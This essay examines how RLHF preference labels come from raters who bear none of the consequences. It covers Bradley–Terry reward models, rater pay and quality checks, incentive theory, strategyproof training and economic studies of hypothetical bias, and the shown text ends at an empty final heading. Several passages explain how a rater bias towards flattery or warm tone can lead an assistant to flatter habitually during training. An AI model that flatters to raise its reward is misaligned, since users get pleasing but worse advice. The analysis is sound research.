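# Preference labels from raters who do not bear the consequences

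## What raters are asked to do and what they do not bear

Companies that build AI assistants train them partly on people's opinions of their answers. They show a person, called a rater, two answers to the same question and ask which is better. The recorded choice is a preference label, and companies use large numbers of these labels to adjust the model. A hired rater usually did not ask the question and will not act on either answer.

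Suppose a tenant writes that the heating has been out for a month and asks whether to stop paying rent until the landlord repairs it. Answer A is warm and brisk, says yes, and includes a letter to send. Answer B asks where the tenant lives, warns that unpaid rent may give the landlord grounds for eviction even if the heating is broken, and suggests first making a written complaint and calling the housing authority. The rater has a few minutes, some guidelines about helpfulness and tone, and no training in housing law, and picks A. Some weeks later the tenant has either working heating or an eviction notice, but the rater has moved on to hundreds of other comparisons and will never learn which it was.

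The rater in this example may be careful and honest. Even so, judgments from raters who do not bear the consequences might consistently push training in a wrong direction, and feedback tied to what happened to the tenant might do better. Whether either is true depends first on what developers do with the label.

### From a label to a trained assistant

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) represents a preference label as four items: the prompt, the first answer, the second answer, and a number that is 1 if the rater preferred the first answer and 0 otherwise. The label does not record the rater's reasons or doubts. Some developers collect a little more information and then discard it. In 2022, raters for Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, could mark how strongly they preferred an answer. Anthropic threw out the weakest preferences and gave all the others equal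 weight, according to *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of what developers disclose. The dataset Anthropic published contains about 160,000 pairs.

Developers commonly use the labels to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers raters will favour. It gives each answer a score, r. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, connects the scores to the raters' choices:

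P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The right-hand form is a logistic function of the difference between the scores. If answer A scores 1.5 and answer B scores 0.5, the difference of 1 gives A a 73% chance of being chosen. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Training starts from the raters' choices and adjusts the scores to fit them, so if 73 raters in 100 choose A, its score ends up about 1 higher than B's.

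The probabilities depend only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten to both leaves them unchanged. A comparison therefore cannot record that both answers were bad. If A and B would each have made the tenant lose the flat, one would still be ranked above the other.

The next step is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The reward model can score millions of answers that no person reads. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) explains the appeal of this approach by contrasting it with older methods, in which an engineer had to write the goal as a formula. Learning agents found loopholes in such formulas; some quit a game early to avoid losing points. Comparisons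 avoid the formula, and they ask less of people than demonstrations do, because a rater can judge an answer without being able to write a good one. This advantage also allows people who know no housing law to end up judging housing advice. Some developers skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on the pairs, a method called direct preference optimization, but the assistant still learns from the same labels.

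Raters who bear no consequences might be careless or might share a mistake, and collecting more labels won't fix a shared mistake. Liu and colleagues model a careless rater as someone who attends to a fraction of the comparisons and chooses at random on the rest. If 73% of attentive raters would choose A, and raters attend 80% of the time, A's share falls to about 68%, and the gap between the scores shrinks from 1 to about 0.78. A still wins, and with enough labels the ranking comes out right. If attentive raters instead share a mistake, such as taking a warm tone for competence, more labels only make the reward model more confident in the wrong answer.

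### Who does the rating

The best-documented case is InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI described in 2022. Chalkidis recounts that 40 contractors, hired through the freelancing site Upwork or the data company Scale AI, ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and that most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers. The company told raters to put helpfulness to the user first when they labelled training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) quotes the researchers' statement that they were "aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and notes that they used 75% agreement with their own judgments as a soft cut-off when choosing raters. Anthropic's crowdworkers had more freedom in 2022. They wrote their own messages to the model, chose which of two replies to continue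 with, and largely decided for themselves what "helpful" meant, though people who are paid to invent questions rarely need the answers.

Developers have disclosed much less since. Chalkidis found nothing further on how OpenAI hired or prepared raters for GPT-4 or later models, up to GPT-5 in 2025. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has one paragraph on its crowd workers. They do "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing through outside data platforms, which must meet the company's standards on pay and workplace safety. The paragraph gives neither the platforms' names nor the pay rates. Publicly minded projects disclose more. *PLLuM* (2025) describes a family of Polish models whose team drew its raters from its own staff and an outside contractor. To get consistent labels, the team tested the outside applicants on sample tasks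 and held group debriefings so that everyone read the guidelines the same way.

Josh Dzieza's reporting for The Verge, published in Chinese by 凤凰网 as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), follows an out-of-work writer under the pseudonym Katya. She signed a contract with the data company Mercor, installed monitoring software, and joined several hundred people writing example questions, ideal answers and long lists of criteria for judging them. Nobody told her whose model she was training or what the project was for; managers spoke only of "the client". On a later project she judged other people's conversations with a chatbot, many of them apparently by users in Malaysia and Vietnam practising English. The criteria included tone and how well the chatbot followed instructions, but she could not have known whether anybody's English improved.

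Katya's first project was part of a larger shift towards paid experts. According to 凤凰网, people in the industry worried that chatbots trained on ratings had become good at sounding clever but were still too unreliable for serious use. Programming was the exception, because a computer can run the code and check the result. Financial analysis and advertising copy can't be checked this way, so AI companies began paying professionals to write detailed criteria for good work. Mercor says it has about 30,000 professionals on its platform each week. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce of laid-off corporate staff, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Experts' knowledge of how cases like the tenant's tend to end is valuable, but they don't know how this one ended.

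AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* found that median advertised pay for jobs in law, medicine and finance open to US residents ranged from $24 an hour on one platform to $300 on another in early December 2026. Actual earnings may be lower. In Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, 160 US data workers reported a median of $15 an hour. More than half of those with a target time per task felt it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% of all respondents said they regularly received tasks they lacked the training for. The union ran the survey with the campaign group TechEquity, and it covered several kinds of data work, so the percentages are only a rough guide to the conditions of preference raters. Still, raters prefer Answer A to Answer B when they are rushed or don't know the subject.

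Raters' pay does depend on how they work. According to an extract from Dzieza's article on Longreads, decent earnings depend on satisfying each platform's "unique and mysterious recipe of productivity metrics". *Users as Annotators* (2025) lists the usual quality checks, which include comparing raters with one another and slipping in questions with known answers. But preferences seldom have known answers. If careful people, including the expert checker, each have a 70% chance of choosing A in a comparison, a fully careful rater will agree with the expert 58% of the time. A rater who flips a coin on every fifth comparison will agree 56% of the time, so telling the two raters apart takes a lot of checking. Liu and colleagues calculate that, on three of the four public datasets they examined, bringing the error down to a reasonable level takes between 100 and 500 inspected labels per rater.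 They point out that a company that could afford this could have the experts do the rating.

They recommend showing raters some of the same comparisons twice. If careful raters never change their minds, they agree with their own earlier answers every time, while a rater who occasionally answers at random does so 90% of the time, which is a much easier difference to spot. This is a sensible test of attention, but a rater who picks the same warm, wrong answer both times passes it. None of these checks involves asking the tenant how the answer worked out.

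Not all raters are hired to rate. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that chats that users report through thumbs and feedback buttons may go into training, along with data from employees' use of internal models. *Users as Annotators* goes further and proposes that ordinary users compare answers side by side.

Developers can also prompt an AI model to judge another model's answers against written principles, and Chalkidis describes a growing reliance on such feedback. Model judges are cheaper than human raters but do not always agree with them. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), three people earning about $18 an hour read another user's profile and compared a personalized answer with a plain one. Their average rating was 3.18. Llama-3.3-70B, judging the same kind of material, averaged 4.02, and its ratings correlated only weakly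 with theirs (0.38). The comparison included only three human raters, and none of the raters, human or model, was the user in the profile.

### Four things a rater may lack

Saying that all these raters lack "skin in the game" treats four conditions as one, though they don't always occur together.

A rater has a *stake* if they gain or lose depending on how good their judgment is. Katya's income depended on her work, but a worker paid according to hours and productivity metrics has a stake in meeting the metrics, which is a stake in good judgment only where the metrics track it. *Influence* means the rater believes the judgment may change what happens; economists and jury researchers call this consequentiality. Because it is a belief, instructions can alter it. The raters in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* read an explanation of how the researchers would use their judgments,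 while Katya did not even learn the client's name. *Outcome knowledge* means the rater sees what followed from an answer before judging it. *Own use* means the rater asked the question and will act on the answer.

A tenant who reads Answer A and immediately clicks the thumbs-up has own use but no outcome knowledge. That tenant could lose the flat by following bad advice, but has almost nothing to lose by rating it carelessly. A housing lawyer who reads the file a year later has outcome knowledge without own use. The table gives the typical position of each kind of rater, though individual projects differ.

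| Rater | Stake | Influence | Outcome knowledge | Own use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract worker | Little; pay follows hours and checks | Often unclear | No | No |
| Paid expert | Little, though pay is often higher | Often unclear | No, only experience of similar cases | No |
| User of the assistant | In the answer, hardly in the rating | Uncertain | Seldom, when rating at once | Yes |
| AI model | None | No clear equivalent | Only if a developer supplies it | No |

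Whether consequences matter is really four questions, one for each thing the rater may lack, and a developer who wanted to act on the answer would need to know which one led to the bad label. If the rater chose A out of haste, paying for accuracy might help. If the rater assumed that nobody would use the label, an honest explanation of its use might be enough, and would take little effort. If the rater tried hard but could not foresee the eviction, a bonus would produce more effort but the same mistake. The only remedy is to find out what happened and show it to the rater, or to train on the outcome itself. If the rater understood the law but misjudged the tenant, who would gladly have traded some legal risk for heat that week, the developer should have asked the tenant.

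## What theory predicts about answers that cost the respondent nothing

Long before anyone trained chatbots, economists asked why people would answer carefully or truthfully when the answer doesn't affect them, mostly with voters and survey respondents in mind. Their work suggests that a rater in this position might put in little effort, use the answer to express something, or have no particular reason to tell the truth. Any of these can produce bad labels, but only some bad labels lead a reward model to rank the worse answer higher.

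### The price of taking care

Take a rater who earns $15 an hour and, after a quick look at two answers like the tenant's, picks the better one 65% of the time. Six more minutes spent looking up eviction rules would raise that to 85%. Six minutes of the rater's time are worth $1.50, and they buy a 20-point better chance of a correct label. If the company pays a bonus for each correct label, the extra care is worthwhile when

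0.20 × bonus > $1.50, so bonus > $7.50.

That is half an hour's pay for one label, and it assumes the company always knows which label is correct. If the company checks one label in ten, the bonus on each checked label has to exceed $75. If it checks every label but the checker is right only 85% of the time, and errs independently of the rater, care raises the chance of matching the checker by 14 points instead of 20, and the minimum bonus rises from $7.50 to about $10.70. With no bonus, care only takes up the rater's time. An hourly worker doesn't lose the $1.50 directly, but a productivity target has much the same effect.

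Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, treat this as a game between a company and a rater. The company inspects some labels and pays a bonus on top of the base wage if the rater passes. The rater chooses the effort that best balances expected pay against trouble. The company does worse than it would if it could see effort directly, and quadrupling the number of inspected labels cuts this loss by only somewhat more than half. The error of an ordinary statistical test falls much faster, exponentially with the size of the sample, but here raters respond to the test. The more accurate it becomes, the more safely a rater with a comfortable margin can cut back to just above the pass mark. Pay that rises in proportion to measured quality works better in theory. Liu and colleagues had calculated in *How Humans Help LLMs* that quadrupling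 the inspections then cuts the loss to about a quarter.

The inspected labels must also come from comparisons with clear answers. The golden-questions team chose the comparisons on which an existing reward model was most confident. On most of six datasets, the model's choices in its most confident tenth matched human labels more than 90% of the time. In a small experiment with 90 people, raters who got all of these hidden test questions right were also more accurate on the other comparisons. The test catches raters who aren't reading. But a quick look is enough to answer such obvious questions, so a rater could collect the bonus without looking up eviction law. And if the reward model and the earlier raters both overrate warm answers, the test may reward raters who do the same, unless human experts screen the questions, as the team suggests.

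What does a rater do when care isn't worth the trouble? The models above have them choose at random, or nearly so, which adds noise that more labels can average out. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, give a less comforting answer. They consider someone who can find out how good each option is, but at a cost, and who decides sensibly how much to find out. For two options, the chance of choosing A works out as

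P(A) = exp((v_A + α_A)/λ) / (exp((v_A + α_A)/λ) + exp((v_B + α_B)/λ)).

Here v is how good an option really is, α reflects how promising it looked beforehand, and λ is the cost of information. As λ rises, choices depend less on v and more on first impressions. If warm, confident answers are usually better, judging by warmth is a reasonable shortcut for a rater who wants to save effort, but it can bias the ratings and will fail in cases like the tenant's, where the warm answer is wrong.

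### Voting to say something

Suppose a voter would be $10,000 better off if one side won an election, and has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding it. AIER, an American economic research institute, calculates that the vote's expected financial value is one cent. But the voter is certain to get the satisfaction of voting for what they believe in. If that satisfaction is worth even a nickel to them, a rational voter may vote against the side that would make them richer.

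Brennan and Lomasky (1994), in *Democracy and Decision*, argue that fully rational voters will not consistently vote for the outcomes they prefer. A shopper who picks one thing has to give up another, but as the economics blogger DBx (2019) explains in *Quotation of the Day*, a voter gives up almost nothing because the result will almost certainly be the same either way. Brennan and Lomasky therefore expected voting to encourage "extremes of expression, both altruistic and malicious".

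How much of this carries over to raters is unclear. A rater might choose the answer that takes the tenant's side in order to stand up for the underdog, or the cautious answer because it feels responsible. In the second case, the urge to express something improves the label. The theory explains why respondents give the outcome so little weight, but it doesn't predict which way their answers will lean. Raters also get little satisfaction from expressing themselves in the three hundredth comparison of the day, made in private for an unnamed client. For most paid rating, haste seems a more likely cause of bad labels. Expressive answering is more plausible where the comparison touches on politics or morals.

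### A small chance of influence

Raters also have far more influence than voters. OpenAI's 40 contractors each supplied, on average, a fortieth of InstructGPT's labels. A theory of surveys by the economists Richard Carson and Theodore Groves explains why this influence may still not be enough.

Carson and Groves (2010), in *Incentive and Information Properties of Preference Questions*, call a survey question consequential if respondents believe their answers may influence a decision they care about. A question is inconsequential if the answers can't influence anything or the respondent doesn't care what is decided. So a contractor who is sure that her labels will shape a model still faces an inconsequential question if she will never use the model and doesn't care how it turns out.

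Economic theory makes no prediction about answers to inconsequential questions, because every answer leaves the respondent equally well off. People might well still tell the truth out of habit. When a question is consequential, even a very small chance of influencing the outcome can give respondents a reason to be truthful. For example, a city might ask residents whether to set up an advice line for tenants, funded by a compulsory charge of $20 per household. A resident who values the line at $30 gains $10 if it goes ahead. If saying yes raises the chance of that by p, yes is worth p × $10 more than no. This is $10 if the resident's answer decides the matter and one cent if p is one in a thousand, but yes is the better answer in both cases. A resident who values the line at $12 would lose $8, so no is the better answer at any p above zero. If p is zero, neither resident has this reason to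 be truthful.

In *Probabilistic Influence and Supplemental Benefits* (2004), Carson, Groves and colleagues set out the conditions: there are only two options, everyone has to pay if the project goes ahead, more support never makes the project less likely, and the answer doesn't influence any other offer. They also ran a field experiment, and Carson, Groves and List reported in *Consequentiality* (2014) that its results were consistent with the theory.

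One cent is enough to decide how a resident answers if they already know what they want, but it won't get anyone to spend six minutes finding out. For the rater in the earlier example, who gets no bonus, a correct label would have to be worth more than $7.50 if it settled the matter for certain, and more than $7,500 if it had a one-in-a-thousand chance of settling it. Carson and colleagues allow for this in a version of their model where answers become noisier as the chance of influence falls, because people put less effort into them. Five cents' worth of satisfaction from self-expression would also outweigh the cent. So if raters care about the result, truthfully telling them that their labels matter might be enough to make them sincere without making them careful.

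Preference labels meet some of the theory's conditions and break others. A choice between two options favours truthful answers, because with three or more a respondent may do better by backing a second choice that has a chance of winning. But a label on one pair of answers also shifts the reward model's scores for similar answers. Carson and colleagues show that truth is not reliably the best policy when a response influences more than the question asked. Carson and Groves give examples from market research. Shoppers who would like the option of buying a new product have a reason to exaggerate their interest so that a company launches it. Asked about a product already on sale, the same people have a reason to act as if the price bothers them more than it does.

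### When a bias changes the ranking

Surveys of what people would pay are usually used to compare a project's value with its cost. Suppose households say a park is worth $30 to them but would pay only $15, and it costs $20 per household. The exaggeration leads the city to build a park that people don't want at that price. (Experiments have to show how much people actually exaggerate.) Preference labels compare two answers with each other, so exaggerating the value of both may do no harm.

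Suppose the better answer has a true value of 6 and the worse one a value of 5. Multiply both by any positive number k and the better answer stays ahead, since 6k is always more than 5k. Only the Bradley–Terry probability changes:

P(better answer preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (6 − 5))).

With k = 1 this is 73%, rising to 88% if raters inflate everything twofold and falling to 62% if they care half as much as they should. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proves the general version, that if raters are equally inattentive to every comparison and have no other bias, the reward model learns the true values multiplied by a constant. The constant can do some harm, though the assistant still moves towards the right answers. Developers usually penalize the assistant for moving too far from its starting point during training, and doubling all the scores has the same effect as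 halving that penalty.

Now suppose raters overvalue one feature, such as flattery. The better answer contains none and gets no bonus, while the worse one gets a bonus of 2:

| | True value | Flattery bonus | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better answer | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Worse answer | 5 | 2 | 7 |

Raters now choose the better answer 27% of the time instead of 73%. In general, the order flips whenever the difference in bonuses is larger than the difference in true value, so comparisons between answers of similar value flip first. The data can look normal when this happens. Xing shows that a consistent taste for a certain style fits the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, so the reward model can predict the raters' choices perfectly and still be wrong about which answer is better.

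Even a flattery bonus too small to flip many of the labelled pairs can lead the assistant to flatter habitually once training starts. A bonus of 0.5 would leave the 6 ahead of the 5. But the assistant tries many other answers during training, and its score rises whenever it adds flattery that lowers an answer's true value by less than 0.5.

Such a bonus might arise because raters value the right qualities but can't observe them. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) draws on psychological research in which people judge qualities they can't observe from cues they can. A rater may care about accuracy but reward confidence, because confidence is visible. People in these studies also have only partial insight into which cues they use, so asking raters for their reasons may not reveal the problem. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) suggests another source: raters under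 sustained psychological strain come to prefer answers that offer unconditional validation, and this preference grows with longer exposure to distressing material. Tests of this hypothesis have been proposed, but there are no results yet. If it holds, the bias comes from working conditions, and giving raters a stake in the outcome would do little to reduce it.

Low effort makes a feature bonus more dangerous. Xing writes the log odds of choosing one answer over another, which in the Bradley–Terry model is simply the difference between their scores, as

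log odds = default + attention × true difference in value.

The default covers anything that sways the rater without reflection, such as format, order or tone. In the earlier example, flattery adds 0.5 to the worse answer's score. A fully attentive rater still prefers the better answer, by 6 to 5.5. A hurried rater who registers only 40% of the true values but the full effect of the flattery prefers the worse answer, by 2.5 to 2.4. Lower effort can therefore reverse the ranking even though the bias itself hasn't changed.

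Attention that varies from one comparison to the next can make a ranking wrong even if raters have no taste for flattery. In an example of Xing's, three answers, Best, Middle and Worst, have true values of 2, 1 and 0. The faults of Worst are obvious next to Middle but harder to spot next to Best, perhaps because Best and Worst are written in a similar style. Raters choose Best over Middle 60% of the time, Best over Worst 60% of the time, and Middle over Worst 88% of the time. The majority is right in every comparison, but no set of three Bradley–Terry scores reproduces all three percentages. The closest fit gives Middle about 1.1, Best about 1.0 and Worst 0, because Middle beat Worst much more often than Best did.

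Real data show some sign of this. Xing examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from different models, and found inconsistencies of this kind that were too large to be due to chance. Uneven attention would produce them, but so would a mixture of voters with different tastes.

A more basic difficulty is that a near-even split between two answers can mean that they are about equally good, or that one is much worse in a way few raters noticed. Xing calls the first case "hard because close" and the second "hard because hidden." The tenant's two answers are an example of the second. Xing also proves that comparisons alone can't separate the two explanations, because any ranking can fit the labels under some combination of attention and defaults. Collecting more of the same labels therefore doesn't help. Telling the two cases apart requires other information,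 such as the judgment of a rater who has looked up the law, or news of what happened to the tenant.

### Raters who care too much

Having no stake in the result can also be an advantage in a rater. If an association of landlords supplied the raters for housing advice, those raters would have influence over the assistant and care a great deal about how it turned out, and they might choose labels that favor landlords.

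Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study raters who want to steer the trained model. In the paper's simplest example, put here in terms of housing advice, one rater cares only about warmth and the other only about legal accuracy. The assistant can adopt a balanced style, with 0.5 units of each, or a warm style, with 0.75 units of warmth and no accuracy. Training picks the style with the higher total value to the two raters. If both are honest, the balanced style wins by 1 to 0.75. But if the first rater labels every comparison as though accuracy were as bad as warmth is good, the balanced style appears to be worth nothing to this rater, its total drops to 0.5, and the warm style wins. The lie raises the first rater's real benefit from 0.5 to 0.75 and cuts the other's from 0.5 to zero.

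Training is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting their preferences, whatever the other raters do. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that existing methods for combining labels from people with different preferences are not strategyproof. For one of these methods, they construct a case in which a single rater makes the result almost arbitrarily bad by pretending to care strongly about something nobody cares about.

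A method that prevents this altogether is called strategyproof. In the worst case, a strategyproof method with k raters achieves no more than 1/k of the best possible average benefit, which is 2.5% for 40 raters. The proof relies on a classic theorem about elections, which shows that when there are more than two options, a voting rule that nobody can manipulate must either always follow one particular voter or only ever choose between the same two options. Either kind of rule can give a poor result, because that voter may want the opposite of what everyone else wants, or both options may be useless.

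The result assumes that each rater's values are a weighted sum of known features of the answers, that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the comparisons are fixed in advance, and that nobody is paid for honesty. It also assumes that the aim is to maximize the average benefit to the raters, who stand in for the whole population. The 1/k limit describes the worst case, and the loss could be much smaller when raters disagree in ordinary ways. Real raters might also be unable to lie to much effect, because a useful lie requires some idea of what the others want and how the developer combines the labels.

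Developers can do much better if they accept that raters will have a small incentive to lie. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose estimating each rater's weights separately and taking the median for each feature, with a cautious allowance for error. Exaggeration has little effect on a median. If three raters put weights of 1, 2 and 3 on warmth, the median is 2, and it stays at 2 if the third rater claims 300, while the average rises from 2 to 101. The possible gain from lying shrinks as each rater labels more comparisons, and with enough raters and enough labels from each, the result approaches the best possible one. This also assumes, roughly, that training can turn each feature of the assistant up or down without affecting the others. That assumption is doubtful for warmth and accuracy, because the accurate answer is sometimes bad news.

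Disinterested raters avoid the problem without any of these mechanisms. Katya didn't know whose model she was training, so she had no motive to steer it and no way of telling which direction to push. But a rater who doesn't care which answer wins may not care about getting it right either. In principle, a bonus for correct labels can give a rater a reason to be accurate without giving them a stake in the assistant, provided someone can establish which labels are correct.

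## Economic experiments comparing hypothetical and real choices

People may answer carelessly or insincerely when nothing depends on the answer. Economists have run experiments since the 1970s to find out how often they do and how much difference it makes, usually by asking some people what they would pay for something and asking others to actually pay. They call the difference between the two amounts hypothetical bias. According to *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to* (Crane, 2018), interest in it grew after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, when lawyers had to work out what the damage in Alaska had cost.

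### A juicer in two rooms

Cummings, Harrison and Rutström (1995), in *Homegrown Values and Hypothetical Surveys*, ran one of the best-known experiments of this kind. They randomly assigned adults from a church group to two rooms, showed them an electric juicer without its price tag, and asked whether they would buy it at a stated price. In one room, the instructions said the sale was imaginary. In the other, anyone who said yes had to buy the juicer. About four in ten people said yes to the imaginary sale, and about one in ten to the real one. Chocolates and pocket calculators produced gaps in the same direction.

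People were assigned to the two rooms at random, so both groups should have liked juice about equally, and the payment probably caused the gap. But a real sale changes several things at once. The buyers had a stake, because a careless yes would cost them money. They had influence, because their answer decided whether the sale took place. They were also going to use the juicer. Neither group had outcome knowledge, since nobody had lived with the juicer for a month before deciding. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether stake, influence or own use made the difference.

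Carrying out every sale becomes expensive when each person makes a dozen choices, so many later experiments pick one choice at random at the end and carry out only that one. Because participants don't know which it will be, they have a reason to take every choice seriously. These choices still differ from ordinary shopping. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, 2021) is a two-part review of almost 60 experiments on the environment, consumer goods, health and transport. Its second part lists 39 comparisons with experiments that had some real consequences, but only seven with choices people made in everyday life without researchers influencing them. If people also behave better than usual when they pay in front of a researcher, the true gap between hypothetical and everyday choices could be larger than the measured one.

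### How large the gap is

Several meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, have estimated the size of the gap. An early one is List and Gallet's *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?* (2001). Murphy, Allen and colleagues rechecked its data and put together a stricter collection in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (2003). *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) covers only things people buy for themselves. *Understanding Hypothetical Bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) and *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias* (Atozou, Tamini and colleagues, 2020) include more studies of both private and public goods. The usual measure is the amount people said they would pay divided by the amount they really paid, so a ratio of 1 means no bias.

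| Meta-analysis | Studies | Measurements | Imagined payment divided by real payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| List and Gallet | 29 | 58 | About 3 on average |
| Murphy and colleagues | 28 | 83 | 2.60 on average; median 1.35 |
| Penn and Hu | 131 | 908 | Nearly 2 on average |
| Atozou and colleagues | 87 | 462 | 2.11 on average; median 1.41 |
| Schmidt and Bijmolt | 77 | 115 | 1.21 on average |

Much of the disagreement comes from a few very large ratios. Suppose five studies find ratios of 1, 1.1, 1.35, 1.6 and 8. A reviewer could defend any of four summaries of these results. The average is 2.61 and the median is 1.35. Averaging the logarithms of the ratios, as Schmidt and Bijmolt do, gives large values less weight and produces 1.80. Leaving out the 8 as an outlier lowers this to 1.24.

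Some of the enormous ratios may reflect differences in procedure as well as hypothetical bias. Two of them in List and Gallet's data, 28.20 and 25.79, came from a single study of how much money people would demand to give something up. That study asked an open-ended question when the money was imaginary and held an auction when it was real, which may explain part of the gap. Murphy and colleagues included only studies that asked about willingness to pay and used the same procedure for hypothetical and real choices. They also found 16 apparent coding errors in the earlier data, but correcting them hardly changed the conclusions.

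The overall ratio also depends on the mix of studies. More than a third of the measurements that Atozou and colleagues collected come from surveys that tried to correct the bias. These measurements have an average ratio of 1.42 and a median of 1.08, compared with 2.52 and 1.58 for the rest.

The lowest figure in the table may be too low because of an arithmetic error. Schmidt and Bijmolt treat their average of 0.1889 as a natural logarithm and convert it to a ratio of 1.21. But they also excluded two outliers, with eightfold and ninefold gaps, and report their values as 0.9079 and 0.9582. Those are base-10 logarithms; the natural logarithms would be about 2.1 and 2.2. If the other 115 values are also in base 10, the average overstatement is 54% rather than 21%, and much of the conflict with the other meta-analyses disappears.

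These numbers don't support a precise estimate, but a typical survey without any correction seems to overstate what people actually pay by roughly half, and a few overstate it many times over.

The studies agree less on what makes the gap larger. Three of the meta-analyses found more bias for public goods than for private ones, a 2017 review by Foster and Burrows found less for public goods, and Atozou and colleagues found no reliable difference. Familiarity may predict the gap better. *Task familiarity and contextual cues predict hypothetical bias in a meta-analysis* (2012) reports that adding these two factors to variables from standard theory substantially improved predictions of the bias. Schmidt and Bijmolt found more bias for specialty goods, which take shoppers a lot of effort to assess, than for everyday ones. Raters often judge answers on subjects they don't know, so they are more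 like shoppers assessing an unfamiliar product.

### Choosing between two options

Preference labels are choices, and the evidence is mixed on whether asking people to choose reduces hypothetical bias. Murphy and colleagues found that it does, and Penn and Hu found less bias in choice experiments, in which people pick among products that differ in quality and price. For consumer goods, however, Schmidt and Bijmolt found that inferring what people would pay from their choices overstated payments more than asking them directly.

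The word "choice" covers very different questions. Murphy and colleagues count a yes-or-no question such as "Would you buy this juicer at this price?" as a choice, though the only options are the juicer or nothing. Choice experiments often offer several products along with an option to buy nothing, and much of the bias appears in how often people take that option. In a 2004 experiment by Lusk and Schroeder, which Haghani and colleagues describe, people choosing among beef steaks were more likely to buy one when the purchase was hypothetical than when it was real. But the extra amount they would pay for a better steak did not differ significantly between hypothetical and real purchases. An experiment with salmon gave the same result.

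Suppose a shopper would pay $8 for a plain steak and $10 for a tender one with real money, but would offer $4 more for each when the money is imaginary. If each steak costs $11, the shopper chooses the tender one in the survey but buys neither with real money. The survey wrongly predicts a sale, but it correctly measures the $2 difference in value between the steaks. A shopper who had to take one of the two at the same price would choose the tender one whether or not the money was real.

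A standard preference label is like the forced choice, so being too generous to both answers does no harm. Haghani and colleagues found this pattern in many studies across several fields. People exaggerate how much they would pay in total or how often they would buy, but their trade-offs between features look similar in hypothetical and real choices once researchers allow for differences in noise. This is the most reassuring result for preference labels in the economic literature, but it rests partly on studies that found no significant difference, and a small experiment can miss a difference that exists.

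Swiss citizenship votes allow a comparison of hypothetical and real choices outside shopping. Some municipalities used to let voters decide on individual applications from foreign residents, after sending them descriptions of the applicants. Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015), in *Validating Vignette and Conjoint Survey Experiments Against Real-World Behavior*, asked a sample from the same population to judge invented applicants with similar descriptions, then compared how much each characteristic, such as country of origin, affected the survey answers and the real votes. The survey version that showed two applicants side by side came closest, with estimates that were on average within about two percentage points of the effects in the real votes.

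That version closely resembles a preference label, and the result is evidence that a hypothetical comparison can reproduce the weights people use in a real decision. But the Swiss voters didn't bear the main consequences either; the applicants did. A survey can accurately reproduce a vote that is unfair to the applicant, just as a rater's label can match a careful expert's even when the tenant loses the flat.

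In other experiments the trade-offs did change. Johansson-Stenman and Svedsäter (2012), as described by Haghani and colleagues, found that people overstated what they would give to a wildlife campaign but not what they would pay for a morally neutral voucher. Their explanation is that people enjoy seeing themselves as good, and hypothetical giving lets them do so without spending money. In a Japanese-led study of food, information about taste had more effect when participants had to buy and eat the product, while information about health risks had more effect when they only imagined doing so.

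A change like this can reverse a choice, just as a flattery bonus can. Raters might similarly give too much weight to whatever sounds responsible or kind, because they don't bear the consequences of the rest of the answer.

Raters may give too little weight to inconvenience. In a laboratory experiment by Krčál and colleagues, also in the Haghani review, some participants really had to wait and others only imagined it. The imagined value of avoiding the wait was 70% of the real one. At that ratio, someone who would really pay $4 to avoid a wait would say $2.80 in a survey, and would turn down a hypothetical offer to skip it for $3 that they would accept in practice. Several studies of drivers also found lower values in hypothetical choices, though others found the opposite. A rater judging advice to visit three different offices may similarly underestimate the burden of queuing because they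 don't have to do it.

Seven of the ten health studies in the review found little or no hypothetical bias. Nearly all of them compared survey answers with real decisions, such as which treatment patients took or which drug doctors prescribed, and all ten compared answers and actions from the same people. But a patient choosing a treatment for their own illness has good reason to think carefully, even in a survey. These studies are therefore better evidence about people who will use the answer themselves than about hired raters.

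Making a choice binding, as in a real purchase, gives people a stake in the outcome, but they still choose before they know what it will be. Araña and León compared predictions from a choice experiment with later market shares. The predictions were very accurate at the start but could not reproduce how the shares changed over time, possibly because buyers learn from experience and adjust.

### What closes the gap

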